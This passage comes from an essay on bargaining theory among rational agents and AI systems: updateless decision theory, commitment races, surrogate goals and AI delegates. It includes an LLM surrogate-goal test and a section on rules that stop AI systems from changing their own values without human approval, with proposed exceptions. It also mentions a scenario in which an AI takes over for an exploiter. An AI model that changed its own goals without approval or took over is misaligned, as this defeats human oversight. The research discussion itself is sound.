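An updateless deliberator doesn't need to bind itself by signing or announcing anything, as long as the rival can predict its response. It compares whole plans from the standpoint it had before any threat arrived. Suppose the rival predicts exactly. The deliberator loses 20 if it plans to pay, because the rival then makes the threat, and nothing if it plans to refuse, because no threat comes. So it plans to refuse, and would refuse even if a threat did arrive.

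Refusing can be the better policy even if the rival's predictions are imperfect. If the rival is wrong with probability *e*, a deliberator that pays loses 20(1 − *e*) on average, and one that refuses loses 30*e*. Refusing is better when *e* is below 0.4, so the rival has to be right more than 60 per cent of the time. An updateless deliberator would pay a rival that was only guessing, unlike one that followed a flat rule against giving in to threats.

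Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with the decision theorist Abram Demski, explains the idea with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Someone who is good at predicting your choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying gains you nothing. But before the toss, a plan to pay is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. It still gives weight to the world where the coin landed tails, although it knows it isn't in that world.

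Comparing plans is harder outside a puzzle, because the deliberator has to work out what its rival would have done if the deliberator's own way of deciding had been different. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises a close relative of updatelessness, proposed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on this point. Their theory asks an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives a different output from its real one, but they don't explain how to calculate what would follow. They list this as the theory's main open question.

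### What an agent gives away by learning

Learning is normally useful. If a survey shows that half the land floods, the deliberator can build on the other half. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. But the theorem assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does, and a rival that predicts the agent violates this assumption.

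In 2024, Soto argued that agents therefore face a trade-off between using information and keeping their bargaining strength. In Chicken, a cautious driver might plan to watch the other driver and go straight only if the other swerves. If the other driver learns of this plan, they will go straight, even if they were too nervous to do so before. Merely thinking about a rival can tempt an agent to adapt in the same way, which drives the commitment races described earlier.

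Soto argues that learning everything and then deciding which information to use only moves the problem to that decision. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, rivals can influence it. Otherwise, the agent is following a fixed plan and ignoring the information.

Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness has never meant refusing to learn. On this view, an updateless agent learns by reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. For example, the deliberator could plan to build wherever the land turns out to be dry, but to refuse 20 units even if the rival has bound itself to demanding 80. It could then safely read every report about the floods and the rival.

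Soto agrees, and says the difficulty is in writing the plan. Before learning about its rivals, the agent has to decide which news about them may affect its actions, and the right decision depends on what it already believes. An agent that expects most rivals to adapt to it will plan to ignore their demands, while one that expects most of them to have committed blindly will plan to give way. If two agents each expect the other to adapt, both will hold out.

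A reader of Soto's essay suggested that agents should respond to what they work out by thinking but be updateless about what they observe, so that they would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two kinds of information, or that every rival would respect it.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent that commits early may also have overlooked something. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) examines this with a version of Chicken in which Alice's opponent, a predictor, moves first and foresees exactly what she will do. Alice loses 10 if both go straight, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the predictor swerves, which is her best outcome.

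A "Normal" predictor does whatever is best for it, given what it foresees. If Alice would swerve on seeing it go straight, it goes straight and she loses 1. If she would go straight regardless, it swerves. So Alice should plan to always go straight against a Normal predictor. A "Crazy" predictor goes straight whatever it foresees. It may still be rational, with unusual preferences or a commitment based on an idea of fairness that Alice has never come across.

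Let *p* be the probability that Alice initially assigns to the Crazy type. If she always goes straight, she loses 10*p* on average. If she swerves whenever the predictor goes straight, she loses 1 every time. Swerving is therefore better when *p* is above 0.1.

Suppose *p* is 0.05, so Alice plans to go straight, and she then sees the predictor go straight. A Normal predictor would have foreseen her plan and swerved, so this one must be Crazy. An updateless Alice still goes straight and loses 10, although she could lose only 1 by swerving. She does so because her plan loses 0.5 on average, while a plan to swerve would lose 1.

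Now suppose Alice had never thought of the Crazy type, rather than having thought of it and judged it unlikely. She plans always to go straight and expects any predictor to swerve. When the predictor goes straight instead, she thinks of the Crazy type for the first time.

A "closed-minded" Alice keeps to her plan and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given the Crazy type at the start, had she thought of it, and chooses the best plan for that probability. She doesn't count the predictor's move as evidence about which type it is. If her answer is 5 per cent, she still goes straight. If it is 20 per cent, going straight would lose 2 on average, so she swerves.

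A Normal predictor can exploit this by going straight, because it can foresee that doing so will make Alice think of the Crazy type and swerve. When *p* is 0.2, open-mindedness lowers Alice's payoff by 1 against the 80 per cent of predictors that are Normal and raises it by 9 against the 20 per cent that are Crazy, for an average gain of 1.

The post also considers a version of Alice who revises her plan only when no rival could exploit the revision. In this game, she would always go straight. No policy can always be both unexploitable and best by the agent's revised probabilities. The post argues that when the two conflict, the agent should choose the plan that is best by those probabilities.

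### How likely a new possibility should seem

An open-minded agent needs a way to choose the revised probability. Alice could assign equal probability to every type she knows of, which makes the Crazy type 50 per cent likely. But if she divides Normal predictors into nine kinds, the Crazy type drops to 10 per cent, which makes swerving and going straight equally good, and if she divides them into ten, she goes straight.

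Philosophers haven't found a rule that settles this. Bayesian epistemology, the study of rational degrees of belief, has a standard rule for responding to evidence. One proposed rule for responding to new ideas is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities you already knew about. Richard Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* argues against this rule. Suppose you think a friend is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of a quarter, which raises the chance that your friend is a liberal from a third to a half.

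Pettigrew then took six arguments for the standard rule about evidence, applied them to new ideas, and found that they supported three different rules. One allows any response, one sets modest limits, and one is implausibly strict. Two open-minded agents with the same history could therefore become aware of the same threat, and one could give in while the other held out.

A rival can exploit this freedom too. If Alice gives every type an equal chance, a Normal predictor that wants her to swerve could describe ten kinds of Crazy predictor to her, so that she thinks a Crazy one more likely. Alice would do better to ask how rivals come to exist, for example what sort of evolution or training would produce a driver who likes crashing. The post favours something like this.

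### Can rivals choose what the agent thinks of?

One commenter on the post objected that any way of taking back a commitment gives up value, because a commitment is strong only if it can't be undone. The commenter thought Alice should simply estimate the chance of meeting a committed opponent, allow for being wrong, and then decide whether to commit.

The post's authors replied that Alice gives up nothing by the standard she should care about, which is the probabilities she would have started with if she had already thought of everything she has thought of now. They agree that she should set aside some probability for "something I haven't considered", and that this may stop her from making reckless commitments. But once a particular possibility occurs to her, she still has to choose whether to judge her plan by the old probabilities or the new ones.

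The reader also pointed out that a "Crazy" predictor could be a normal one that committed first. This makes the choice harder, because the number of such rivals depends on how agents like Alice behave. Suppose 30 per cent of rivals commit in advance when they expect open-minded drivers, but only 5 per cent do when they expect closed-minded ones. A closed-minded driver then loses 0.5 on average and an open-minded one loses 1. Before revising her plan, Alice should consider how many rivals would commit because of the revision.

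Kokotajlo raises a related worry, that rivals could decide what an agent becomes aware of. A rival could see that an agent is open-minded and threaten it in a way it had never imagined. The agent wouldn't update on the threat, but it would revise its starting probabilities to include threats of that kind, and then give in. Rivals would race to do this to each other. Kokotajlo grants that starting probabilities may be harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs, because a threat the agent had already considered wouldn't change them. But he doubts that this solves the whole problem.

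The authors answered that an agent fully aware from the start would also have planned to swerve, and Normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. So the agent is no worse off than if it had known everything. On their account, rivals have a reason to make an agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know.

That would be reassuring if rivals told the agent everything, but a rival can mention only the possibilities that help it. Suppose 20 per cent of predictors are Crazy, but 60 per cent of those swerve at the last moment. If Alice knew all this, she would go straight, for an average loss of 0.8. If a rival tells her only that 20 per cent are Crazy, she expects to lose 2 by going straight, so she swerves and loses 1. The rival has led her to the wrong plan without saying anything false. Alice can partly protect herself by imagining as many possibilities as she can before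 her rivals suggest any.

### Learning which starting point to trust

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a different reason to revise an updateless policy, one that applies even when the agent has overlooked nothing. UDT stands for updateless decision theory. In Demski's version of counterfactual mugging, the mugger comes back every week to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the toss had gone the other way, the mugger would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. The calculation is the same each time, so a strictly updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the benefit of a world that it knows doesn't exist.

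An agent's starting beliefs may also include absurd possibilities. Demski imagines an agent that starts out assigning a 50 per cent chance to being in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. The agent then lives its whole life on Earth. Updateless agents usually pay in counterfactual muggings, but if the lizards' reward is large enough, this one will refuse to, because a policy of updating earns the reward in Lizard World. Agents need to start with a wide range of possibilities in order to learn, and a wider range will include more absurd ones like this.

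Demski describes one remedy, eventual learning, without fully endorsing it. The agent stays updateless about what it has learned recently, but eventually accepts each fact and plans accordingly. It would pay the weekly mugger for a while and then stop.

In bargaining, the length of the delay would affect whether a rival gains by committing early. Suppose the early committer binds itself indefinitely to demanding 80 of 100 units, and values units 10 per cent less for each year it waits. If the deliberator accepts the commitment as a fact after four years and takes the remaining 20, the early committer's 80 units are worth about 52 today, more than the 50 it could get at once by proposing an even split. If the deliberator takes five years, they are worth about 47, so a rival that knows this does better to propose the even split. But if the rival has already committed, the deliberator waits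 five years for its 20 units.

One objection is that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now to prevent the update. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that one with crude starting beliefs would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance.

Suppose engineers want an AI system to be updateless from the standpoint of human beliefs, but aren't sure which of two descriptions of those beliefs is right, and one of the descriptions would lead to a catastrophe. The engineers would surely want the system to find out which is correct and then stop giving weight to the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which starting beliefs they endorse. They should be updateful about that question, even if they are updateless about how a coin landed. In the discussion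 of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people who wrote the 2023 post pointed out that their proposal had also allowed for such changes, through reflection on how to set starting probabilities.

In 2025, DiGiovanni took up Jesse Clifton's suggestion to extend the idea. The agent would follow whatever plan a maximally wise version of itself would have chosen at the start, so that any kind of intellectual progress could change the plan. But the agent has to define "wise" before it becomes wise. Suppose an AI system defines its wisest self as one that has its present list of possibilities and its present method of setting probabilities. If it later concludes that reasoning from starting probabilities was a mistake, it is still committed to reasoning that way. DiGiovanni therefore asks how little detail a definition can have and still be good enough to lock in, but hasn't found an answer.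 An agent under pressure from rivals may have to lock in a definition without knowing the answer.

### When the agent's values mature

Updateless decision theory usually assumes that an agent's values stay the same, while a deliberator expects its values to change. One contributor to an online discussion of the theory doubted this assumption, arguing that an agent that goes back to a standpoint so early that it doesn't know who or where it is could hardly know what it cares about. The contributor suggested that the agent should also go back to its earlier preferences, including those about how its values ought to develop. This suits a deliberator, whose strongest wish may be that its values come from careful reflection. A plan chosen from that standpoint would let it change its mind about forests, hospitals or fish.

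Many such changes don't benefit rivals. If the deliberator has won 60 units and decides to spend them on hospitals instead of forests, no rival is better off. The danger comes when new values lead it to accept less.

In the earlier fish farm example, the deliberator could have 60 units and let its rival farm fish on the other 40, or have 30 units and a promise of no fish farms anywhere. If fish matter, each farmed unit is as bad for the deliberator as losing 3 units. A deliberator that has never thought about fish takes the 60. Suppose the rival presents good evidence that fish suffer and announces that it is going to farm them. If the deliberator becomes certain that fish matter, the first deal is worth −60 to it and the second 30, so it takes the second and gives up 30 units. A rival that had never wanted to farm fish could do this just to get the land.

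The deliberator can't sensibly ignore the evidence because of who presented it, since the evidence may be right. But it can ask what it would have planned at the start if it had thought both of fish and of rivals who bring up fish for gain. Let *r* be the probability that the rival would farm fish even if nobody would ever pay it to stop. If the deliberator plans not to pay, it gets 60 against a pretender, which then has no reason to farm, and −60 against a real farmer. Refusing to pay is better when

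60(1 − r) − 60r > 30

which means that *r* is below 0.25. If the deliberator has only some credence *c* that fish matter, it should refuse when *r* × *c* is below 0.25. A deliberator can therefore let its new moral views change its policy, provided that it also considers how rivals would respond to the new policy. This doesn't fully protect it. When it does pay, some of the rivals it pays will be pretenders, and every rival has a reason to look like a real farmer.

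It may also help to notice when changes of mind always favour the same party. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes a principle, proposed by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, that rational agents should not expect their preference rankings to change as they become aware of more possibilities. If the deliberator can foresee that every round of talks with a rival will leave it willing to accept less, then either its present demand is too high by its own standards or the rival is choosing what it hears.

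### Whether capable agents will manage unaided

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet an apparently committed rival. On his view, a sane agent answers an extreme demand with something like the acceptance rule described earlier, so a rival gains nothing by committing sooner.

According to DiGiovanni in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, updatelessness may save agents from careless commitments, but it doesn't stop two careful agents from clashing. If each refuses to let its demand depend on the other's, they are again playing a game of Chicken in which both choose at once. Each will go straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and they may start with different beliefs. In the first game of Chicken, going straight took more than 99.9 per cent confidence. Disasters on that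 scale therefore require extreme overconfidence on both sides, but ordinary overconfidence is enough when a clash would do less harm.

Soto adds that greater intelligence may not help much. A more capable system finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining resembles playing a copy, since cleverer agents get better both at coordinating and at taking a little more than their share. Soto thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences will coordinate easily without falling into commitment races. It also isn't clear which agents would last longest. Those that stake everything on their starting beliefs may eventually lose a bet that ruins them, and those that always adapt may lose their resources to exploiters.

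Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, isn't sure that the problem has a good solution even in principle, and has made little progress on it since 2009. Perhaps everyone will try to win the race as cleverly as possible, with some trading and cooperating along the way. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody knows how to resolve this structural problem, and explained that the earlier remarks described what a solution would have to achieve.

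Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to handle commitment races well, but isn't confident that the AI systems people actually build will be rational in this sense. Their makers might give them a standard textbook theory of rational choice, which recommends giving in to committed rivals. As a safeguard, a young system could commit only to not thinking in detail about what hostile rivals may demand until it has studied bargaining and found a policy with good properties. That would keep fear of imagined demands from pushing it into a hasty commitment, though a rival could still announce its demand. DiGiovanni would also leave the choice of bargaining strategy to later, more capable systems, but wants people to make sure first that those systems can use safe Pareto improvements.

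Dai is less hopeful about systems that learn how to bargain from people or defer to them. People often give in to threats, including empty ones, and future threats may be unlike any they have faced. An exploiter could demand not only money but also that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and let that system take over. Kokotajlo agreed that a system that defers to people will bargain only as well as they do. If advanced AI leads to terrible conflict, Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance, possibly more than half, that this will be the reason.

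## Changing values so that threats do less harm

The deliberator could also change what it cares about, so that rivals gain less by threatening it or do less harm when they carry out a threat. The mildest change of this kind is a surrogate goal, a harmless concern that an agent adopts so that rivals threaten that concern instead of something the agent really minds losing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. The name comes from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

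In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her values so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he makes it, she loses nothing she cared about before the change.

### What each side gains

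In the running example, a rival can destroy something worth 30 units to the deliberator, losing 5 itself, and demands 20 units not to. Suppose the deliberator gives in to such threats 60 per cent of the time. It now adopts an aversion to a platinum sphere, which the rival would lose 4 units by making, and gives in to threats to make the sphere equally often. The deliberator's losses below are measured by its original values.

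| | Threat to the target | Threat to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's average gain | 10 | 10.4 |
| Deliberator's average loss | 24 | 12 |

The rival does slightly better by threatening the sphere, because it loses less when its threats fail. The deliberator loses half as much, because failed threats no longer hurt it. It still loses 20 units whenever it gives in, and Baumann stresses that a surrogate goal does not reduce this loss.

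The deliberator has to give in to the new threat about as readily as to the old one. If it gave in to threats about the sphere less than 58 per cent of the time, the rival would do better to threaten the target. If it gave in 80 per cent of the time, it would lose 16 units on average, still less than 24, but the rival would gain about 15 from each threat, so more rivals would make threats. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to leave threats about as attractive as before. If a change made threats much less attractive, rivals could have a reason to punish the deliberator for it, and they would aim the punishment at its original goals.

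A deliberator that only pretended to mind the sphere would be tempted to refuse every demand, since by its original values refusing loses nothing and paying loses 20. It needs to actually change its values or bind itself in some other way. An updateless agent would not have to change its values, because the best plan from its earlier standpoint is to take threats against the sphere seriously.

### Choosing the goal

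A surrogate goal should not distract its owner from everything else. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur, so Alice would rarely have to do anything about them. Alternatively, she could mind them only when someone makes one to carry out a threat, but then she would need to tell threats from hard offers, which is difficult.

The surrogate goal should also have little to do with the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could attack both goals with one death threat. Even with an unrelated goal, a rival who wants a more frightening threat might threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann suggests making the aversion grow with the size of the sphere, so that a rival can threaten to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

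A rival that does not believe in the surrogate goal will threaten the original one. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) argues that convincing the rival is difficult because people mostly infer what others value from what they do. Alice avoids danger every day, so Bob can see that she wants to live, but a well-chosen surrogate goal gives her almost nothing to do. She could convince him by spending money on hunting for platinum spheres, but that would leave less for her other aims. AI systems might avoid this expense if their makers could let outsiders inspect their goals.

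Rivals may also know things the deliberator doesn't about what they would lose by carrying out a threat, such as how third parties would react. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this case. Suppose most rivals would lose 5 units by destroying the target, but those with no reputation left to protect would lose only 3. If a rival would lose 4 units by destroying the sphere, the disreputable rivals would still rather destroy the target. Reducing that loss to 2.9 would lead them to destroy the sphere instead, but it would also raise the other rivals' average gain from a threat from 10.4 to 10.84. If preparing a threat took 10.5 units, the other rivals would then find it worthwhile.

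Parties who care about the same thing also have to coordinate their surrogate goals. Suppose Alice's relatives all want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on the whole family, but a threat against one surrogate goal puts pressure on only one person, so Bob may go back to death threats. Baumann proposes that people with similar goals should adopt similar surrogate goals, but nobody has a method for arranging this. Some people might prefer an unusual surrogate goal that few rivals would bother to threaten.

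### A test with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. Each of its 101 scenarios pairs an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on adverts attacking the user's business, with a surrogate threat to burn the same amount. The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary one.

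Instructing the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers to ordinary threats worked best, and a three-prompt method came close. The first prompt asks whether the text contains a surrogate threat, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third asks for a decision in a new conversation that contains only the rewritten version. The new conversation is useful because a model that knew nobody would get hurt might refuse more often.

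The researchers also wrote 1,216 situations in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these situations by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while extra training changed them by about 9. The three-step method therefore did best overall.

These results cover only the threatened side, since no rival had to choose what to threaten. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old and could only give in or refuse. Real victims have more options. For example, a business can answer hostile adverts with favourable ones, but it is unclear what the matching response to burned money would be.

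### Adopting the goal before making demands

In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. If the deliberator chose its demand knowing that a surrogate goal would soon make clashes harmless, it would hold out more readily, as it would if it expected to renegotiate. If it adopted the goal first, it would mind the surrogate outcome as much as a real clash, so it would demand no more than before.

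Knowing that surrogate goals would make threats harmless can tempt someone to act differently long before any negotiation. Oesterheld imagines handing resources to an AI system in 20 years. It would be a problem if this knowledge changed many of Oesterheld's decisions before then, including how to train AI systems. A rival that expected such changes would have good reason not to cooperate.

The researcher Vojta Kovařík argues that this kind of influence is extremely hard to avoid or detect. In Kovařík's example, bandits ambush a merchant's caravan. If the caravan gives in, each side gets 3, and if it resists, each loses 2. The two sides then learn of an agreement under which the bandits come unarmed and the caravan treats them as if they were armed. If the caravan gives in to the unarmed bandits, each side gets 4, but if it resists, the merchant keeps 9 and the bandits lose 1.

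Whatever the merchant does, the bandits do better by leaving their weapons at home. The merchant then does better by telling the caravan to resist. The bandits end up losing 1 instead of gaining 3, so if they can earn anything by farming, they give up banditry. The same reasoning leads to a bad result when Kovařík replaces the bandits with rangers who charge caravans a fee and keep the forest clear of monsters. When merchants stop paying, the rangers leave, the route becomes too dangerous and the merchants get nothing. If the rangers could publicly commit to staying armed, they would, and the merchants would pay.

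A real surrogate goal would make this less likely, since a guard who feared a harmless weapon as much as a sword would have no new reason to resist. But the merchant could still hire braver guards. This might happen without anyone intending it, if merchants grew richer when their guards resisted more often and other merchants copied them. Kovařík concludes that surrogate goals won't solve every problem with threats, but doesn't expect them to be useless.

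Oesterheld found another weakness, the "justification gap". An agent should not necessarily adopt a surrogate goal just because it beats the agent's usual way of bargaining, since a third strategy might be better. In the example above, a surrogate goal reduces the deliberator's average loss from 24 to 12. If the deliberator could instead bind itself to refuse every threat, it would lose nothing to rivals that foresaw this and 30 to those that didn't.

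One possible answer is for the deliberator to adopt the surrogate goal first and only then consider whether to refuse all threats. Refusing deters rivals as well as it did before, and a rival that fails to foresee the refusal makes a sphere instead of destroying the target. This works only against rivals that know about the surrogate goal but misjudge how the deliberator will respond. DiGiovanni and colleagues try a different solution, a renegotiation stage that aims to leave both parties at least as well off as they would be without it, whatever strategies they started from.

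Another objection, which led Yudkowsky to reject the idea, is that once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with a second surrogate goal, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that she could also come to value keeping her new goals, but that ruling out all changes would be a mistake if she later found other good reasons to change them. An agent that is still working out its values expects to find such reasons, so it would need to fix its concern for the sphere and leave its other values open.

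### Rules against AI systems changing their values

Developers have good reason to stop AI systems from rewriting their own goals, because a system that could do so might drop the goals people gave it. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a flat ban could also rule out surrogate goals. Its example is a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal, however useful. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any human.

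If surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before its other commitments, that exception would probably apply too late, because the system would already be at war. Developers could instead approve a surrogate goal in advance or train it into the system from the start. They could also let the system commit to treating certain harmless threats as real without changing its values, which is enough according to the agenda. A rule about changing values would then need to specify whether it covers such policies.

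A loosely worded exception is risky because a system with bad goals might describe any change it wanted as a surrogate goal. According to the agenda, a narrow exception would probably pose little danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports that the center's researchers have begun to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out such methods, but that very few people are working on the agenda.

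### Caring about less, or needing less

A deliberator could go further and stop caring about whatever its rivals can damage. In the running example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival will threaten the target, which gives an average loss of 2.4 units. If the deliberator stopped caring about the target, nobody would threaten it, but the deliberator would also have no reason to look after it. By its original values, the change is worthwhile only if the deliberator is less than 8 per cent likely to neglect or sell the target later, because losing the target would be 30 units worse than keeping it.

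In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses the related danger of replacing a complex value with something simpler, as when schools that care about education pursue test scores. A deliberator who chose concerns for being hard to threaten would be selecting for something even further from what matters, because being easy to damage doesn't make a thing less valuable. Many of the things people care about most, such as their children, are easy to harm.

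Baumann mentions a proposal by Stuart Armstrong to limit how bad an agent considers any outcome. If the deliberator counted every loss above 15 units as a loss of 15, it would never give up more than 15 units to prevent one, whatever a rival threatened. But it would choose a 90 per cent chance of losing 3,000 units over a certain loss of 16, because it would count them as losses of 13.5 and 15.

The deliberator could also adopt values that a small amount of resources would satisfy. Suppose it needs 20 units to give all its members good lives and has no use for more. It would then lose nothing by accepting the early committer's demand for 80 of the 100 units. But it would be in a weak position if it held 60 units and a rival threatened the 20 it needed. It would give up the other 40 to remove even a 1 per cent chance of losing those 20, whereas an agent that valued every unit equally would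 give up at most 0.2. The deliberator's rival could then use the 40 units to make its next threat. And if the deliberator later decided that it needed more than 20 units, it would already have given up the rest.

### Coming to value refusal

The deliberator could instead come to hate giving in. If it minded conceding to a threat as much as losing 15 units, paying the 20 would feel like a loss of 35, which is worse than losing the target. It would refuse, and a rival that knew this would leave it alone. Baumann considers this a hostile change that may provoke punishment, and suggests adopting a surrogate goal beforehand to draw the punishment away from anything important.

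Economists have studied when such tastes benefit the people who have them. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed treating preferences as products of evolution. In their approach, people act rationally on whatever preferences they have, but a preference spreads only if its holders do well in material terms. In a simple game where the players knew each other's preferences, Güth and Yaari found that a taste for reciprocity, repaying good with good and bad with bad, was stable.

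The running example shows why it matters whether others can see a preference. Suppose some victims judge their losses accurately and pay the 20 units, while stubborn ones always refuse. Rivals recognise a stubborn victim with probability *o* and leave it alone. As long as fewer than four in five victims are stubborn, rivals gain by threatening those they don't recognise. Accurate victims then lose 20 each and stubborn ones lose 30(1 − *o*) on average, so stubborn victims do better when *o* is above one-third. If rivals can never recognise stubborn victims, those victims lose 30 each, and their numbers shrink.

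*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies how preferences evolve in two-person games in general. If players can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes, which leave no joint gains unused, can be stable. If they can't, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game as measured by actual payoffs. Hidden preferences can't influence an opponent, so a player who misjudges their own interests only loses by it.

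Dekel and colleagues found that some inefficient equilibria that are stable when preferences are hidden become unstable if players have even a tiny chance of seeing each other's preferences. For example, suppose everyone in a population follows a custom that gives each person a payoff of 1 when both partners follow it. Another custom would give them 2 each, but partners who follow different customs get nothing. A few newcomers who are happy with either custom can switch to the better one whenever they recognise each other, and otherwise behave like everyone else. They do better than the others, however rarely they recognise each other.

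Glimpses of another player's values have to be clear to make a difference. According to *A note on evolution of preferences*, if what players see tells them almost nothing, every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing their action, remains stable, however often they see it. A rival that could occasionally read an AI system's values would therefore affect it more than one that constantly picked up vague hints. A society that publicly debates whether it should ever give in to threats gives rivals plenty of evidence, but that evidence doesn't show that it is stubborn.

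In *The dynamic evolution of preferences* and related work, Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel looked for conditions that hold across many games. They found that evolution need not remove preferences that differ from people's real interests, because such preferences can change how opponents behave to the holder's benefit, even when opponents see them imperfectly.

In small groups, a taste for punishment can succeed even if nobody can identify who has it. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations* shows this for a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Suppose five people play every other member of the group once in each role, and proposers offer 1 out of 10. If one of the five always rejects such offers, that person earns 36 in total and each of the others earns 31. Each rejection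 loses the punisher 1 and the proposer 9, and nobody rejects the punisher's own offers. With these numbers, the advantage disappears once the group has ten members.

This may be relevant to a world with only a few great powers, but the punisher gains only relative to the others. Everyone would have earned 40 without the punishment. A deliberator should want a taste for punishing only if its influence depends on how much it has compared with its rivals, or if its rivals would learn to make better offers.

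### Deciding about values too early

All these changes have the drawback that a deliberator meant to settle its values by reflection would settle some of them by asking which ones help it bargain. Whether a taste for refusal deters rivals has nothing to do with whether refusing is right. Suppose a neighbour threatens to stop trading with the deliberator unless it closes its fish farms. The deliberator studies the question and concludes that closing them would be worth 10 units for the sake of the fish, and that keeping the trade is worth another 3. If it hates giving in as much as losing 15 units, it keeps the farms open.

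One reply is that strategic influences have already shaped everyone's values. If Güth and Yaari are right, people may resent unfair treatment partly because resentment was useful to their ancestors. But that is no reason to add more resentment on purpose, and a society might decide on reflection that it already has too much.

The objection is weaker against surrogate goals, because they leave open what the deliberator will decide about fish, forests and hospitals. The deliberator still has to know how much to mind the sphere, which depends on how much it would mind losing the target. Baumann considers defining the goal as whichever one the agent would choose after working out the details, but doubts that rivals could threaten something so vague. A deliberator could instead mind the sphere exactly as much as it minds losing the lake at any given time. If it concluded that fish don't matter,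 it would stop caring about the sphere as well.

Dropping a concern is harder to correct than committing to refuse threats. An agent that has stopped caring about a lake has no motive to reconsider, while one that has only committed to refusing threats against the lake still cares about it and can look for a better policy. A bargaining policy can also provide most of the strategic benefits of new values, as long as rivals believe the agent will follow it. The best reason to change values instead is that rivals might find them easier to check. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises this possibility for AI systems that fully take over their owners' bargaining, but lists it as a question for research.

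Human societies have less to gain, since few people can choose what to care about. Baumann suggests that a whole society might teach its next generation to care about an arbitrary goal, and that the anger people feel when someone burns a flag or a holy book already works a little like a surrogate goal for the success of their country or religion. But such goals carry a risk, because people can turn violent over a burned flag even when nobody has threatened them.

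## Delegating negotiation to committed AI agents

A deliberator that can't easily change its own values can instead send a delegate with fixed instructions to negotiate. Economists call this strategic delegation, and they call the party that the delegate represents the principal. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI systems to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). An AI delegate might suit a deliberator well because it could hold to a demand while its principal kept thinking about what to use the units for.

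### Why a delegate can win more than its principal

Schelling described delegation as one way to bind oneself. If a delegate's instructions are visibly hard to change, the other side gains little by pressuring it. A delegate may also have its own reasons to be firm. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist, because the case may not be worth the trouble to the motorist, while the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

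Suppose the deliberator would take 20 of the 100 units if it negotiated in person. It hires a delegate with sole authority to sign, who earns one unit for a deal that gives the deliberator at least 60 and forfeits one for signing anything worse. Since the delegate won't accept less than 60, a rival that has seen this contract and hasn't yet bound itself must choose between 40 units and nothing, so it takes the 40. The deliberator keeps 59 after paying the delegate.

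In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed that visible contracts with delegates can make many efficient outcomes stable, including cooperation in one-off games where the principals wouldn't cooperate if they played directly. As with programs that read each other, this doesn't determine which outcome the parties will reach, so their demands can still clash.

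Michael Katz argued in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that delegation loses most of its commitment effect when the other side can't see the contract. Suppose the deliberator tells its rival, without showing the contract, that its delegate must refuse anything under 60. The rival knows that the deliberator would rather have 20 than nothing and so had a reason to secretly let the delegate accept 20. The rival therefore offers 20. If the deliberator was telling the truth, its delegate refuses and both get nothing.

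### What an undecided principal can write down

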